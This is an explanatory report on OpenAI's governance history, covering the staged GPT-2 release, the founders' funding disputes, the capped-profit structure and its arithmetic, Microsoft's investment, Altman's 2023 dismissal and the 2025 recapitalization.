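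EFF's complaint about the lack of outside checking is the strongest, because it applies whether or not OpenAI was sincere. OpenAI partly addressed this in May by sharing the full model with partners, but it selected those partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

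### The case for holding back

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) accepted that the model contained no real algorithmic leap but argued that this was the wrong test, because the hard step in technology is often showing that something can be done at all. He added that every non-specialist he had spoken to was astonished.

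Howard was unsure whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2. He estimated that another organisation could train the model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 if it made mistakes. Withholding it would therefore allow at least a couple of months to prepare. But he expected the worst abuse to come from a foreign government trying to sway an election. A government can afford $100,000 but a small group trying to detect the fakes often can't, so the restriction would keep out many defenders and few of the attackers he feared most.

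Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI more firmly in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, which is posting fake comments to make an opinion look popular. Fake comments in the American dispute over net neutrality were detected because their wording was almost identical, but GPT-2 could vary the wording at almost no cost.

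Zelikman also responded to the claim that GPT-2 was nothing new. GPT-2's design was familiar, but it did far better than earlier models on long passages. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word that requires understanding the whole passage, the previous best model had a perplexity of 99 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. Perplexity measures uncertainty, and a score of 8.6 is roughly equivalent to choosing among eight or nine equally likely words. People score between one and two.

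He did not expect the restriction to last, and predicted that someone would copy the model within a few months. He valued the restriction mostly as practice. Laboratories would one day have to decide about far more dangerous models, and he thought it better to have the first argument over one that could do limited harm. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave the same reason in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), arguing that the field would need many past examples of handling high-stakes research and had to start creating them.

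Calling the decision a rehearsal is a convenient defence for OpenAI, since no finding about GPT-2 could refute it. But OpenAI did not invent this defence afterwards. In its February announcement, the company said it hoped the decision would serve as a case study. Some others followed its example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their text generator, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". In her 2023 review, Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, found that researchers were still divided over staged release.

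In a section of his essay headed "Legislation Needs Hype", Zelikman thought that a flat refusal to publish would attract more attention than a delay, and that lawmakers would not act without attention. This concedes part of the critics' case but also weakens it, because a laboratory would seek publicity whether it sincerely wanted to warn the public or to promote itself.

### Two graduates make a copy

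In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neither had worked with language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted Grover's code and gathered web pages as OpenAI had, by following links that Reddit users had voted for. They had tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about missing details, without success. Google supplied the computing for training, which was worth about $50,000, almost exactly what Howard had estimated in February. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran.

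By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, who trained another copy, reported in *Addendum* that training had taken about a week on a large cluster of Google's chips. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still withholding.

The restriction kept public copies of the full model off the internet for about six months. This depended on cooperation, because until August every group that could have published a full-size copy kept it private. For a well-funded propagandist, the only barrier was a modest cost. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since models of this kind were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI also cited better detection as a reason when it released the full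 model in November.

The replication by two graduates does not reveal why OpenAI withheld the model. OpenAI had predicted such copies in its first announcement. A laboratory that honestly wanted a few months' delay and one that wanted headlines would both have withheld the model, and the graduates would have copied it in either case. The replication does count against one commercial motive, keeping the method secret, because the graduates worked from a paper in which OpenAI had described the model's size, design and data. A company guarding a trade secret would have published something closer to the 2023 GPT-4 report, which omitted all of those details.

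### The 25 days

On 11 March 2019, 25 days after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI announced a capped-profit company through which investors could earn a limited return. Critics thought this explained why it had withheld the model. OpenAI, a nonprofit, had drawn worldwide attention by calling GPT-2 too risky to publish. In the critics' view, that attention would help it attract investors, who would gain if it got into the habit of keeping its weights private. The sequence looked worse the following year, when OpenAI sold access to GPT-3.

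OpenAI had been discussing a for-profit company since 2017, two years before it withheld GPT-2, according to the founders' emails and timeline in OpenAI (2024). In July 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder, proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of that year and add a for-profit business in 2018. Sutskever had calculated that computing hardware alone might eventually cost up to $10 billion. In December 2018, two months before GPT-2, Elon Musk, who had left the board, told OpenAI to raise billions a year "immediately or forget it".

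OpenAI chose which of these messages to publish, and did so to defend itself in Musk's lawsuit. But they date from the time, and they rule out the simplest theory, that GPT-2's fame gave OpenAI the idea of taking investors' money. They are still consistent with a subtler theory, that OpenAI's leaders knew they would soon be asking for billions and so had a reason to want an impressive announcement first. Musk had told his colleagues in February 2016 that OpenAI needed a result significant enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice".

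The same few people made the decisions to withhold GPT-2 and to raise more money, and made them within a month, but that timing doesn't show whether the first decision served the second. Both may have followed from a belief that AI would soon become very powerful and very expensive, which was a reason to publish less and a separate reason to raise more money. Showing that one decision served the other would require something like a message planning them together, or a pitch to investors that used the withheld model as a selling point.

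### What Sutskever wrote in 2016

An email Sutskever wrote on 2 January 2016 is a better guide to OpenAI's thinking. OpenAI had launched publicly three weeks earlier and had no investors and nothing to sell. Someone whose name is redacted in the published version had warned Musk that publishing AI openly could make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a public compilation, reproduces the exchange in full.

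Sutskever took the warning seriously. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would let someone unscrupulous with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. As the technology advanced, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

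Sutskever was writing privately to colleagues and had no customers or regulators to impress, so his email is better evidence of what he believed than any press release. In it, he argued for secrecy on safety grounds three years before GPT-2 and before there was any plan for a for-profit company. Other early documents in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* are consistent with it. In November 2015, Altman planned bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016, Brockman drafted a reply for *Wired*'s fact-checker, acknowledging that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

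OpenAI's openness won it goodwill as a public service, but in the email its chief scientist privately defended openness as a way to recruit people. Self-interest therefore influenced OpenAI's decisions about access from the start, at first in favour of publishing. When OpenAI (2024) answered Musk's lawsuit that March, it quoted the email in its main text but stopped just before the part about recruitment, which VentureBeat printed.

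Musk's "Yup" weakens his later complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024), that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, because he had accepted that OpenAI would become less open. But a one-word reply to a whole email doesn't show which of Sutskever's reasons persuaded him, and it can't count as consent to a deal with Microsoft that nobody had yet proposed.

The email also doesn't directly explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Sutskever was worried about a future AI that might escape human control, while the 2019 announcement was about spam and fake news.

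### Which explanations fit

In a 2025 post on its approach to safety, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that came from the old assumption that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2 and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected strongly. He said that no part of the decision had rested on that assumption, that security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time, and that the new account made caution look foolish (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

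Both sides had a stake in the dispute. OpenAI was by then selling far stronger models and benefited from the idea that its early caution had been excessive, while Brundage was defending his own work. The 2019 announcement supports Brundage's account, since all the harms it listed were ordinary ones that did not require a sudden leap in AI. Clark's comments about practising for human-level AI give OpenAI's version some support, though he could have wanted practice without expecting such a leap.

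The theory that OpenAI was protecting a product fits the record worst. OpenAI never sold a GPT-2 product. In November 2019, eight months after announcing its capped-profit company, it published the full model under a permissive licence that let others build on it. Another developer, DeepTabNine, had already used GPT-2 by July 2019 to make a tool that completes programmers' code. OpenAI did later profit from laboratories keeping their weights private, and EFF had warned in February 2019 that others would come to see the practice as acceptable. But this later benefit is weak evidence that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to establish the practice.

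The wish for attention is harder to dismiss as a motive. OpenAI arranged the press coverage and invited readers to apply for jobs at the end of both its first and last announcements. Publishing the model in November doesn't count against this motive, because OpenAI had already received the attention in February. It is unclear whether OpenAI wanted the attention to start a public debate, recruit staff, attract future investors or do all three.

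The evidence best supports two motives: fear of misuse and a wish to rehearse for more dangerous models. OpenAI's founders had discussed withholding dangerous work since 2015, and OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. In 2019 it did the testing it had promised and then released the full model. Most likely, OpenAI was sincerely worried, overestimated what GPT-2 could do, and welcomed the publicity.

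## How did OpenAI's capped-profit company work?

In March 2019, less than a month after withholding GPT-2, OpenAI moved most of its staff into OpenAI LP, a new company it called "capped-profit." Investors and employees could profit from it up to a limit, and any profit beyond that would belong to the OpenAI Nonprofit, the charity that controlled the company. The founders had been arguing since 2017 about how to raise billions of dollars from investors without giving up their claim to put safety before money.

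### Why donations were not enough

In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. In emails that OpenAI published in 2024, he wrote that having more chips had once only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, so a small group with good ideas could keep up. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and he credited 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly.

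He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost about $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. A well-funded charity could afford that, but he expected spending to grow exponentially towards $10 billion, his upper estimate for the cost of hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

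Donors were giving far less. Musk, the largest donor, gave an estimated $38 million to $44 million, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Brockman's notes of a November 2017 meeting record Musk complaining that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that people named as backers on OpenAI's website had not contributed. Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" if they heard the figure of $10 billion. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He added that when OpenAI lost recruits, the reason was almost always pay. A for-profit company could offer both investors and recruits a share of future profits.

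### The argument over control

The founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit business but could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, hold 50% to 60% of the shares and appoint four directors, with three more seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. In an email that September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected this to change quickly as other investors joined a board of 12 to 16 people. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he told jurors he had also expected new investment to dilute his shares.

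Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted the plan, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that it could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. Within minutes, Musk ended the talks and refused to give more money until they committed to staying, saying he would otherwise be "a fool" paying for their start-up. He later proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and left the board in February 2018.

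In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not challenged Musk's demand for control sooner because they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. This is unusually direct evidence that a conflict of interest affected the two founders' judgment about who should control a technology they considered extremely dangerous.

### Brockman's journal

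Brockman had to hand over his private journal in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a 2017 entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time of the trial in 2026, his stake was worth nearly $30 billion (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he had never put his own money into OpenAI, and that he testified that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission". He had been franker in his deposition, the sworn questioning before the trial, where he accepted that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but said that "it definitely mattered" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*, 2026).

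Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Brockman had been worrying about his own fortune when he should have been finding money for the nonprofit. Brockman rejected that reading, the Miami Herald reported, and said the founders already knew they needed a for-profit company to support the mission. Sherwood News reported that he described the moment as a "fork in the road" between giving Musk total control and raising capital. (It dates the entry to August 2018, but Musk had left by then, so the 2017 date in other reports is more likely.)

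A longer entry from 6 November 2017 caused more trouble. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

OpenAI published more of the entry in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to put these lines in context. It said that Musk was demanding a formal commitment to the nonprofit, and that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then convert. The extra text partly supports this, since Brockman still listed a well-funded nonprofit as an acceptable second choice. But it also contains the line "the true answer is that we want him out", and a prediction that Musk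 would correctly accuse them of not being honest with him. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, thought the notes had several possible readings, some perhaps innocent and one supporting Musk's claim of fraud.

Brockman's journal shows that he wanted to build AGI, to keep it out of one man's hands and to become very rich. Wanting to be rich doesn't make his other motives insincere, and computing was expensive whatever his motives were. But he and Sutskever later wrote the public announcement of the capped-profit company, and at least one of them stood to make a fortune from it.

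### The terms of March 2019

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits. The OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. American law allows this structure. The legal commentator Brunson told Fortune (2026) that nonprofits may earn profits, including through a subsidiary, but can't distribute them to shareholders.

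OpenAI's board approved the founding agreement in 2018, before the capped-profit structure was announced, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The nonprofit contributed assets and received an ordinary partner's interest plus a "residual interest" in return. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that he learned of the structure and of plans to raise $500 million over dinner with Altman later in 2018, GeekWire reported.

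OpenAI (2019) described several protections for its mission. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the company's main legal duty was to its Charter, the statement of principles it had published in 2018. All investors and employees signed an agreement that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Shareholders in an ordinary company may sue directors who lose them money by pursuing some other goal, but OpenAI's investors had accepted in advance that they might lose money this way.

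OpenAI printed a warning to investors in a large purple box at the start of its investment papers. In a later version, it told them that nobody could be sure what money would be good for once AGI existed. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that line in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Altman wrote to Musk in 2022 that the structure also let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

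OpenAI also let only a minority of its directors hold financial stakes in the company at one time, which meant at most three of the eight directors in March 2019. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision to pay investors and employees.

This voting rule was the best part of the design. It dealt with conflicts of interest as Thompson recommends, by giving the decision to people with less to gain, and it did not depend on anyone's good character. In principle it covered the choice between publishing a model's weights and selling access to the model, since investors would profit much more from selling access. But the rule applied only if someone recognised that choice as a conflict and brought it to the board.

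The rule also covered only financial stakes. Altman had none, according to his 2022 message, but as chief executive he still had a great deal of power and reputation at stake in the company's success. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was a director while his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether a foundation's investment would disqualify him from a vote.

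### How the cap divided the money

OpenAI set the cap as a multiple of what each investor had put in. If an investor put in an amount I with a cap multiple of c, and the stake would be worth S without any cap, the division was:

- The investor receives min(S, cI), the smaller of the stake's value and the cap.
- The nonprofit receives max(0, S − cI), which is whatever remains above the cap, or nothing if the stake is worth less than the cap.

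OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake grew to $2.5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $1.5 billion.

| Value of a $10 million stake without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives | Who gains from one more dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
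| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | Investor |
| $900 million | $900 million | $0 | Investor |
| $2.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Nonprofit |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | Nonprofit |

Below the cap, the investor gained from every extra dollar, as in an ordinary company. If rushing out a model raised the value of the stake from $50 million to $60 million, the investor was $10 million richer. This incentive disappeared only after the investor had made 100 times the original investment.

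A cap can still make investors more cautious before they reach it, because they no longer gain from the largest successes. Suppose a $10 million investment has grown to $800 million, and the company could take a gamble with a 10% chance of raising its value to $10 billion and a 90% chance of making it worthless. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $1 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about average returns would take it. With the cap, the investor gets at most $1 billion if the gamble succeeds, so the gamble is worth at most $100 million on average and the investor would refuse it.

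The same investor would behave differently early on. If the stake were worth $50 million and the gamble offered a 10% chance of $1 billion, the gamble would be worth $100 million on average with or without the cap, so the investor would take it.

The cap also gave the nonprofit a financial reason to want the company to become enormous, because the nonprofit would receive profits above the cap. In the $800 million example, the nonprofit receives nothing from this stake if the company is careful, but the reckless gamble is worth $900 million to it on average. However, its directors could not pay that money to themselves, and its ordinary partnership interest also gave it something to lose.

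One reason Altman gave for capping returns was that a company that built AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning practically everything anyone could ever own, and he said one group of investors should not have that. A cap of 100 times suits this purpose better than it suits changing day-to-day incentives, because it would hardly matter to a moderately successful company but would send nearly all the profits of an extremely successful one to the charity.

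### Was 100 times really a limit?

Many people doubted that the cap was a meaningful limit. On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investor would have to make $1 billion before the cap had any effect, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times would have met many of the same goals. Lopatto (2026) reported a private message in which Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, dismissed the term sheet as a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it fitted the story of a noble cause.

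OpenAI replied that the first investors were taking a very large risk, and that it expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. It also expected, if it succeeded, to create value "orders of magnitude" greater than it would owe to investors and employees. This second argument depended on OpenAI's own prediction about AGI, so anyone who thought AGI was decades away had reason to think the cap would never matter.

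Alex Irpan, in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, written the day after the announcement, thought much of the anger arose because OpenAI's defenders kept explaining its reasoning to critics who understood it but did not believe that OpenAI meant it. Irpan found the restructuring consistent with a sincere belief that AGI could come soon. He added that outsiders had no obligation to take OpenAI at its word, since investors had lost money to plenty of technology companies that made similar promises. He also relayed the worry that OpenAI, having changed its structure once, might later raise the cap to 1,000 times.

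OpenAI's growth has since made the cap look less absurd. If the company was worth $3 billion in 2019, its reported 2026 value of $852 billion is 284 times as much. Ignoring dilution, a $10 million first-round stake would have grown to $2.84 billion, of which the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit $1.84 billion, or about 65%.

This result depends heavily on dilution. Each time a company issues new shares, existing investors own a smaller fraction of it. If the first investors' fraction had halved since 2019, their stake would have grown 142 times and the nonprofit would have received about 30% of it. If it had fallen to a third, their stake would have stayed below the cap and the nonprofit would have received none of it. The $852 billion valuation also dates from after the company dropped the cap, and investors would presumably have paid less for limited returns.

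Even so, the critics were right about the years that most shaped OpenAI's habits. On the same assumption, a first-round investor would have reached the cap only when the company was worth $300 billion. At the trial, Musk's lawyers showed 2022 messages in which he complained about a $20 billion valuation, less than seven times $3 billion. By then OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's weights and sold access to the model, and its first investors had as much reason to want more revenue as any other company's investors.

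Musk made a similar criticism in court. He had testified that capped profits would not break the founders' agreement. When OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of this, he said it depended on the cap, and that with a "super high" one OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point", according to Wang's live coverage. Musk owns a competing AI company, but his argument is reasonable.

### Microsoft's billion

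In July 2019, four months after the announcement, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier and received a commercial licence to its technology, GeekWire reported. Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the cap of 100 times did not apply to it. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reports that OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. The public therefore could not tell how much OpenAI's largest investor stood to gain.

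In an email to colleagues that month, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and wrote that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Her email is better evidence than most of the public criticism because she was advising her own company on a deal and had no reason to flatter or embarrass OpenAI.

She also expected Microsoft to make its real money by selling computing to OpenAI, far more than from any capped return on its investment. The cap covered what investors earned from their stakes. It did not cover what one of them earned as a supplier, and Kahn pointed out that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as payments for cloud computing. Microsoft's total revenue linked to OpenAI exceeded $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cited.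 (Revenue is not profit, and a Microsoft executive testified that the company's total spending on OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by June 2026.)

Brockman told Kahn that the deal was consistent with OpenAI's founding principles because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would refuse if a licence conflicted with the mission. But the partnership agreement also gave Microsoft, in effect, a veto over changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

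This weakened one of the promises OpenAI had made in March. It had said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing. After July, such a merger would also have needed the consent of Microsoft, which stood to lose $1 billion. Microsoft's executive testified that the company never refused an approval request, so the veto may have changed nothing in practice. But OpenAI may have avoided requests it expected Microsoft to refuse.

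### Lower caps, then rising ones

OpenAI lowered the cap for later investors, as it had predicted. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online post that collects the public evidence, reports that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". According to the post, OpenAI negotiated a separate multiple with each investor, although a common misunderstanding is that one cap applied to everybody.

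Documents seen by Fortune (2023) fit Altman's description. They showed that Microsoft, which was about to bring its total investment to $13 billion, could make up to $92 billion, or about seven times its money. Venture capital firms buying shares from employees could make up to $150 billion between them. Some early partners would get their original investment back first, and then Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its own investment. OpenAI expected to lose more than $500 million in 2022, so the nonprofit would have to wait a long time for its share.

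A cap of seven times is much stricter than one of 100 times, and OpenAI deserves credit for it, even from critics of the original figure. But the same negotiations also loosened the limit. In January 2023, The Decoder (2023) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI would let the cap rise by 20% a year. Evidence at the trial confirmed this for Microsoft, whose board received a memo that month projecting the $92 billion return, with a footnote about a 20% annual increase starting in 2025.

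If the increases compound, Microsoft's limit after t of them is $92 billion × 1.2^t, or about $191 billion after four. Some increase is arguably fair, because investors who wait decades for their money deserve compensation for the delay. But 20% a year is roughly twice the long-run return on American shares, and an investor whose stake was below the cap and grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it.

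If the same rule applied to the first investors, their cap of 100 times their investment would have passed 1,000 times in 2037. Irpan's worry from 2019 was therefore reasonable, although the cap would have reached that figure gradually. OpenAI had publicly announced that caps would fall for new investors, but the news that caps could rise came from leaked documents.

In 2024 an OpenAI investor told the Financial Times that there was "a lot of talk" of a more traditional investment "so we're not capped on our upside", a remark that Wccftech's *OpenAI Considering Removing Cap On Profits For Investors* repeated. Their interest in removing the cap suggests that at least some investors probably expected by then that it might limit their returns. OpenAI removed it in October 2025.

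### Did the structure make OpenAI's warnings more believable?

The capped-profit structure made OpenAI's warnings about a model more believable when restricting that model cost the company money. Its directors could defend the restriction as their legal duty, and investors had agreed in writing to accept the loss. An ordinary company's executives can also delay a product for safety, but they have to justify the delay to shareholders who never agreed to it.

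Most of the disputed restrictions made money, however. OpenAI could cite misuse as a reason to keep GPT-3's weights private while it earned revenue from the API, and nothing in the capped-profit structure reduced what its investors gained from that. In March 2019 OpenAI planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to pay investors only after it had created safe AGI, but it announced a commercial product 15 months later.

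OpenAI also needed new money every few years, and capping the returns on earlier investments did not change that. In February 2021, while negotiating with Microsoft, Altman wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He had no stake in OpenAI. In 2022 staff worked towards $100 million in revenue, which Altman told them Microsoft's leaders wanted to see before investing as much as $10 billion more. A chief executive who owns no shares can face as much financial pressure as one who does, if the company will run out of money without its investors' approval.

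The founders knew that OpenAI's legal form affected how people received what they said. In September 2017, when Musk still expected to lead the new company, he told the others that they must "not lose moral high ground". In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed ways to keep it. The first was to try to remain a nonprofit, and another was to give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", because officials often mistrusted what companies told them. Brockman was right that a nonprofit's advice would carry more weight. But after 2019 the people giving that advice worked for a company in which they could hold shares, so officials who still treated it as a charity's advice would have trusted it too much.

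## Has nonprofit control constrained OpenAI's business?

From 2019, the OpenAI Nonprofit's board had the legal right to put safety before profit, and investors had agreed in writing to accept any resulting losses. That right makes OpenAI's warnings more believable only if the directors can use it against people who stand to lose money. They used it most dramatically in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back in his job within five days.

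### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chair. The four were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo (who runs the question-and-answer site Quora), Helen Toner (a researcher at Georgetown University) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur). They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

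On paper, OpenAI's 2019 structure worked as intended when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. No investor had a vote. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only Ilya Sutskever had a financial stake in the company.

Altman's firing was reversed within days. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the firing who kept his seat.

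The directors controlled a legal entity, but the company's value lay in its staff, who could resign, and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft and the staff could have rebuilt most of OpenAI elsewhere, leaving the nonprofit in charge of very little.

Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without Altman. But it would be unfair to attribute the revolt to money alone, since the board had given staff almost no explanation and plenty of people would object to losing a popular boss that way. According to the employees' letter, the directors had also told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That could conceivably be true under OpenAI's Charter, but it was unlikely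 to persuade employees.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the firm reported that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, although many outsiders had seen the dispute as a fight between safety and speed. It found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

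In a podcast that May, Toner said that Altman had misled the directors about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told them that he owned its start-up fund. She also said that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever later testified in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

WilmerHale worked for the side that won the dispute and Toner was on the side that lost, but their accounts are compatible. A dispute about candour is also a dispute about safety, because part-time directors who depend on the chief executive for information cannot stop a dangerous release that nobody tells them about.

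The episode is weaker evidence about ordinary restrictions. A board that fails to dismiss a founder might still be able to delay one model by a few weeks, because a short delay does not threaten everyone's shares at once the way a dismissal does.

### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he was risking made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

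Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known of the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents containing the provision and his signature. He was responsible for the terms whether or not he had read them, but the signature doesn't prove he lied, because busy executives sometimes sign things they haven't read. Within days OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

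The agreements damaged OpenAI's safety claims because people outside a laboratory rely on insiders to contradict it. Suppose outsiders think there is an even chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem. If staff can speak freely, there might be a 60% chance that somebody who leaves will talk about a real problem. When nobody talks, the chance of a hidden problem falls from 50% to about 29%. Now suppose the threat to their equity cuts the chance of anyone talking to 5%. The same silence then lowers the chance of a hidden problem only to about 49%, so it is worth almost nothing as reassurance. (The numbers are invented.)

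A former employee who thought OpenAI was overstating the risk of publishing a model's weights would have had the same reason to keep quiet as one who thought it was understating the risk of selling access. The nonprofit's directors also lost a source of information, since people who had just left were among the few who could have told them what the executives had not.

### The end of the cap

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares, and in 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, supervise charities and could object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and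 hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

In a May 2025 letter to Bonta answering a petition against the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

The recapitalization, which replaced one set of ownership claims with another, took effect on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock, with no limit on what it can earn.

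Those proportions have probably changed since. In September 2026 a group of critics put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. That is about 23% of OpenAI's reported value of $852 billion, as one would expect after the company issued new shares to raise money.

Whether the Foundation gained or lost from the swap depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Under the cap, the nonprofit was entitled to whatever was left after investors and employees had reached their limits. If those limits total K and the company is worth V, that was V − K, or nothing if V was less than K, ignoring the nonprofit's smaller ordinary interest. It now gets 26% of V, before any dilution. The old terms were better for it if V − K was more than 0.26V, or equivalently if V was more than about 1.35 times K. Nobody outside OpenAI knows K, so the $500 billion figure below is invented.

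| Company's value | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share as a 26% owner |
|---|---|---|
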